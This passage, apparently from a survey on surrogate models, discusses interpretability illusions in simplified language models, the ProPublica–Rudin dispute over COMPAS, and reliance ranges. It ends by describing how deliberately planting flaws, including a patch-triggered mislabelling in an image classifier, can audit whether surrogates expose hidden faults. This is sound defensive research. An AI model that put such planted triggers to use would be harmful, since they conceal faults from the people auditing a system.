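Attacks can take a network outside the data used to build its surrogate, and so can legitimate inputs with an unfamiliar structure. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied the second case in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified part of a language model, put the simplified part back, and compared the result with the original. The simplified models are deterministic, so they are not probabilistic surrogates, but two of the methods, reducing activations to a few directions of variation and sorting them into clusters, closely resemble the first steps in building the Liverpool surrogates and *LUNA*'s Markov chains.

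The main task was to complete strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer models on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. In the second layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each position, a query and a key, and each position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. To simplify this step, the researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most.

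They then tested the models on different sets of 20,000 strings. Some strings had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string but used different bracket types. On these, a simplified model that kept only four dimensions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new patterns, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often made different predictions. On strings nested more than ten deep, the originals were about 75% accurate. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

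Another simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the best-matching position instead of spreading its attention. This version stayed faithful on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. The simplification removed a fault in the original, which sometimes attended most to the right bracket but still failed because it gave too much attention to others.

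Simplifications based on the training data tended to underestimate a model's abilities in new settings. This is the more dangerous error if the worry is that the model could do something harmful in a setting nobody has tried. For a system that has to work, such as a braking controller, overestimating its performance in new conditions is more dangerous.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. These models had four layers, each with four attention units, called heads, working in parallel. The researchers trained them on Java functions, simplified one head at a time, and tested the results on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals consistently less often in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name used earlier in the function. For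 one head, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. More deeply nested Java produced no noticeable gap.

The likely cause is that the method can discard directions that vary little but still matter, a problem that also affects the Liverpool surrogates. In the bracket models, the strongest directions seemed to encode coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which often sufficed for familiar strings. Including unfamiliar inputs when choosing the directions might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the method could still drop weakly represented features.

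Comparisons on inputs that differed in a planned way revealed these failures, which a test on new examples from the same source would have missed. The planned difference also has to match the intended use, because the version with concentrated attention passed the test on new patterns but failed the one on greater depth. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several together might cause larger departures from the original models.

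More recent work on language models supports the same precaution. Chlenski and colleagues found that models with similar predictions can respond differently to deletions, so they recommend validating a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, whose results carry over only as far as it resembles the organism of interest. Both papers concern surrogates that mislead by accident, but people can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead while their predictions stay the same.

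### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) that COMPAS, software used across the United States to predict future crimes, was biased against Black people. COMPAS was a proprietary score sold by the company Northpointe. Outsiders could see people's scores but not the formula, so part of the article's argument relied on a surrogate.

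ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents two kinds of evidence, one of which compares actual COMPAS scores with what defendants later did. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. This comparison doesn't use a surrogate, so flaws in a surrogate can't undermine it, though whether unequal error rates make a score unfair is a separate question.

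The other evidence is a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. It predicts the log-odds of a medium or high score from race, sex, age group, number of previous offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. Leaving out some terms, the fitted model is

log-odds = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of priors) + …

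ProPublica concluded from its surrogate that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That figure was calculated for men aged 25 to 45 with no priors and a felony charge who did not reoffend. In that group, the surrogate's predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% for a white man and 25.9% for a Black man. For men under 25 with five priors, the chances are 75.5% and 83.3%, a difference of only 10%, so the 45% figure does not hold generally even within the surrogate.

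*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that the regression also misrepresents COMPAS, mainly because of how it treats age. Northpointe's guide gives a formula in which age has a straight-line effect. To test this, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no record or other risk factors. If the effect were a straight line, these lowest scores would fall along one, but they followed a curve. The researchers estimate that the general score drops by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.033 a year until about 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

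ProPublica's regression has only three age groups. By the reconstruction of Rudin and colleagues, a 25-year-old gets about 0.87 points more for age than a 45-year-old, yet the regression puts both in the same group. An earlier version of their paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), notes that Black defendants in these data tend to be younger than white defendants. Some of the missing age effect could therefore show up as an effect of race, much as feature B took credit for the discarded feature M in the running example. (The earlier version also misdescribed ProPublica's regression, as using a straight line for age. The later one corrects this.)

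Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimated age effect from the general score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. The table gives the root-mean-square error of these predictions in raw-score points.

| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

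They argue that an accurate model containing race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, because models without race are almost as accurate. They suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

The first point is right, but the second goes further than the table can support. Suppose race divided defendants into two equal groups, was unrelated to the other inputs, and shifted scores by a constant amount between the groups. The table's improvements in fit would then correspond to a difference of about 0.20 to 0.25 points, which is how much a young adult's score falls over roughly four years of aging. If the other inputs partly revealed race, the difference would have to be larger to produce the same improvements. A small gain in fit can therefore accompany an effect that matters to a defendant.

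A difference of that size also would not prove that COMPAS uses race. Rudin and colleagues did not have the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, and they expect both sets to correlate with race. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe's reply partly supports its critics. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company's representatives called the published formula an informal description and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope, which is consistent with a curved effect of age. But Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had concluded that the link to criminal history seemed weak, but it was somewhat clearer when they reran the analysis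 with arrests. So the critics' reconstruction also gave a doubtful answer because one of its inputs was wrong.

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's claim of bias. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls ProPublica's inference from its fitted model unwarranted and finds accurate models, fitted to the same data, that do not rely on race. Those models predict reoffending rather than COMPAS scores, so they reveal little about what COMPAS does.

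On balance, ProPublica's regression did not justify its claim about how COMPAS treats otherwise similar people, though nobody has shown that the claim is false. There is also no sign in these papers that the regression caused a wrong decision about any defendant. The serious mistakes that Rudin and colleagues describe, including the denial of parole to a man whose COMPAS score was miscalculated, came from errors in the data that people entered into scoring systems.

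### Comparing all the surrogates that fit

ProPublica could have tested its inference by examining many stand-ins instead of one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a model's reliance on a variable as

reliance = (error after switching the variable's values between people) / (original error).

A reliance of 1 means that the switch does not change the error. If the switch raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25, the reliance is 1.25. The method then finds the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to that of a good reference model. In one simulated example, "close" means within about 10%. If reliance on race ranges from 1.0 to 1.4, some accurate stand-ins use race and others do not, and the fit alone cannot show which resembles the real system. If the lowest value is 1.2, every good model of that type relies on race, which is much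 stronger evidence.

Rudin and colleagues note that this method's developers used it on COMPAS to find the well-fitting models that depend most and least on race. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) applies a related idea to individual cases. It fits a family of flexible models directly to the 1-to-10 COMPAS scores, then examines their explanations for why two people from ProPublica's article, one Black and one white, received different scores. It warns that there may be several explanations besides race.

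The range also has limits. Like other perturbations, switching values can create unrealistic cases. The 2018 paper therefore also offers a version that switches values only between people who match on the other variables, but close matches are hard to find when there are many variables. A more basic problem is that the range covers only models built from the measured inputs. If COMPAS depends on work and education items that outsiders could not obtain, the real system may lie outside the range.

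According to Northpointe, every agency that uses its instruments has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. Such an agency could measure the score's sensitivity directly by changing one answer on a questionnaire and recalculating the score. Researchers who have a neural network's weights can do the same with the network, so they have less justification than ProPublica had for inferring sensitivities from a good fit.

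### Planting a known flaw

In all these cases, people learned that a surrogate was misleading only after comparing it with something else. A more deliberate test is to plant a flaw in a system and see whether the surrogate reveals it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) takes this approach with models that predict whether patients will die or become dependent on care. The researchers made three flawed copies of each clean model. A language model then audited them in a blinded test. It could query the models but not look inside them, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

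The auditors also fitted surrogates to the clinical models. The average gap in log-odds between surrogate and model was 0.126 for the language model's surrogates and 0.186 for an analyst's. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.126 is about three percentage points, which is a close fit. But if a flaw added 2 to the log-odds of 3% of patients, missing it completely would raise a surrogate's average gap by only 0.06. For those patients, the flawed model would turn a true risk of 12% into a prediction of about 50%. Planting the flaw lets the auditors check the surrogate on exactly the patients the flaw affects.

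The same test would suit the Liverpool surrogates. A researcher could train an image classifier to change its label whenever a small patch appears in one corner, build the Bayesian network from ordinary images, and check whether any of its important features responds to the patch. They may well not respond, because principal components computed from images without the patch need not include the directions that carry it. In that case, the surrogate's ranking would be a poor guide to hidden faults like the planted one. A response would suggest that the surrogate can detect similar flaws, but not necessarily those that arise in ordinary training, which may be more diffuse and harder to separate from the features a classifier is supposed to use.
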